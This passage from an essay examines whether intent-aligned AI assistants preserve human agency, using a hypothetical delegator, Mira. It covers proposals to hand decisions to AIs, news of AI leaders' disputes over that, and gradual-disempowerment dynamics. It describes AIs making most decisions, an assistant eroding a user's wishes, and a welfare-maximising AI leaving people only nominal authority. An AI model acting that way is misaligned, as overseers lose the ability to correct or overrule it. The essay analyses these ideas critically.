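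The simulation shows that if recommending something makes it more attractive, the effect could matter over years even if it is too small to notice on any one day. The simulation assumes this effect, so it isn't evidence that real assistants have it.

The simulated person also has no desires about her own desires. Adding them makes the problem worse for anyone who hopes to rely on second-order volitions. After a few years of pleasant delegation, Mira's wish might fade, and she would become a wholehearted delegator. An assistant designed to follow her second-order volition would then have no conflict to detect, and the assistant would have helped to remove it.

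Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should count agency separately:

value of an action = expected approval, given what the person intends + effect on people's future agency

The second term includes a penalty for making any worthwhile goal less valuable or harder to achieve. The penalty can be so large that no other benefit outweighs it. Mira's assistant would have to check whether choosing this job for her would leave her less able to choose the next one, regardless of which desires she wants to have. This could protect the wholehearted and wanton delegators, for whom a rule about second-order volitions changes nothing. But it would sometimes mean refusing requests that they fully stand behind, which is more open to the charge of paternalism than refusing Mira's request is.

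Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to increasingly replace people in assessing effects on agency, because people may not notice what they are losing. People would then depend on an AI's judgment about how much they should rely on AI.

A commenter on an online summary of the paper, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, objected that people typically value agency, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect it. The summary's author replied that human values are flexible, and that agency needs priority because a system would otherwise trade it away for other things. Mira's case supports part of each position. Her wish shows that people value deciding for themselves, or at least want to value it, although her request shows that they will give it up for a free Saturday.

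### The case for handing over

Others think that keeping people in control is the wrong aim. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. The essay's conditions for any handover are strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, a record of good decisions when less was at stake, and a willingness to revise their values in response to moral arguments.

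The essay compares this to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to other people. The comparison is helpful, but voters can remove their representatives at the next election. One route the essay favours is giving political rights to AIs, who might become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. People who disliked the results would then have no obvious way to reverse them.

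This case for handing over decisions is mostly about which decisions would be best, and doesn't depend on what people ask for or want to want. Where it does appeal to desires, it appeals to what people would want if they were wiser and more reflective, which is closer to a reflective preference. So it gives a reason not to mind if intent alignment fails to keep people in control, but no reason to think that it would keep them in control.

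In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about handing control to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task. Axios stood by its report.

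None of them appealed to a second-order desire. As Mills describes it, the argument for handing control to AI is that refusing becomes irrational once AI can prevent disasters better than people can. Altman said he wants people to have agency over the future, which is a first-order desire about other people. Wang and Amodei made claims about what society should accept, and those claims could be true even if most people would rather not govern themselves.

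Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to Mira, since picking her job is clearly a task, but harder to apply to a country where AI systems do most hiring, lending and policing as separate tasks. Kulveit and colleagues worry that enough tasks could add up to something like government, without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

### What no one's desires would change

Much of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would operate even if nobody had a conflict like Mira's. For example, the owner of a recruitment agency might want people to make its decisions and wholeheartedly endorse that desire. If a rival let AI make the same decisions for a tenth of the price, she would have to copy the rival or lose her clients, even if an assistant correctly identified which of her desires was most truly hers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who resist such pressures will eventually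 lose their positions to people who don't.

States face similar pressure. According to Mills, Amodei argued in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A government could accept that argument and still wish no such weapons existed.

Some people in the industry seem to see their own work this way. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI lab who expects AI to rule humanity and says, "It's not my preferred outcome." In a lecture at Harvard, OpenAI executive Dean Ball said that the industry largely accepts such a future because people think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). These people resemble unwilling delegators, but their conflict is between disliking where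 things are going and believing they can't stop it. Wanting different things wouldn't change that belief.

Mira could lose control of her career in the same way. If the museum replaces its staff with AI, she will have no offer to accept, whichever of her desires her assistant follows. This would be true even if she had learned to love choosing by then.

Ending competition might not be enough to keep people in control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no rivals and the correct goal of promoting people's welfare could still find it rational to leave them with authority in name only. This is a reason to be careful about replacing intent with welfare as an assistant's target, since people who could no longer overrule the assistant could not correct it.

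People's desires could still make a difference through politics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest regulations that require human oversight of important decisions, along with taxes on AI revenue. Mira could vote for a rule that a person must make the final decision in hiring, even though she lets an assistant handle her own applications. Her vote would count the same whether she cast it because of her second-order volition or because she wants to live in a society that people run. The rule would bind both the recruitment agency and its rival, which an assistant can't do by refusing one user's request. But a rule in one country wouldn't bind competitors in another, and people would have to pass it while governments still had reasons to care how they voted.
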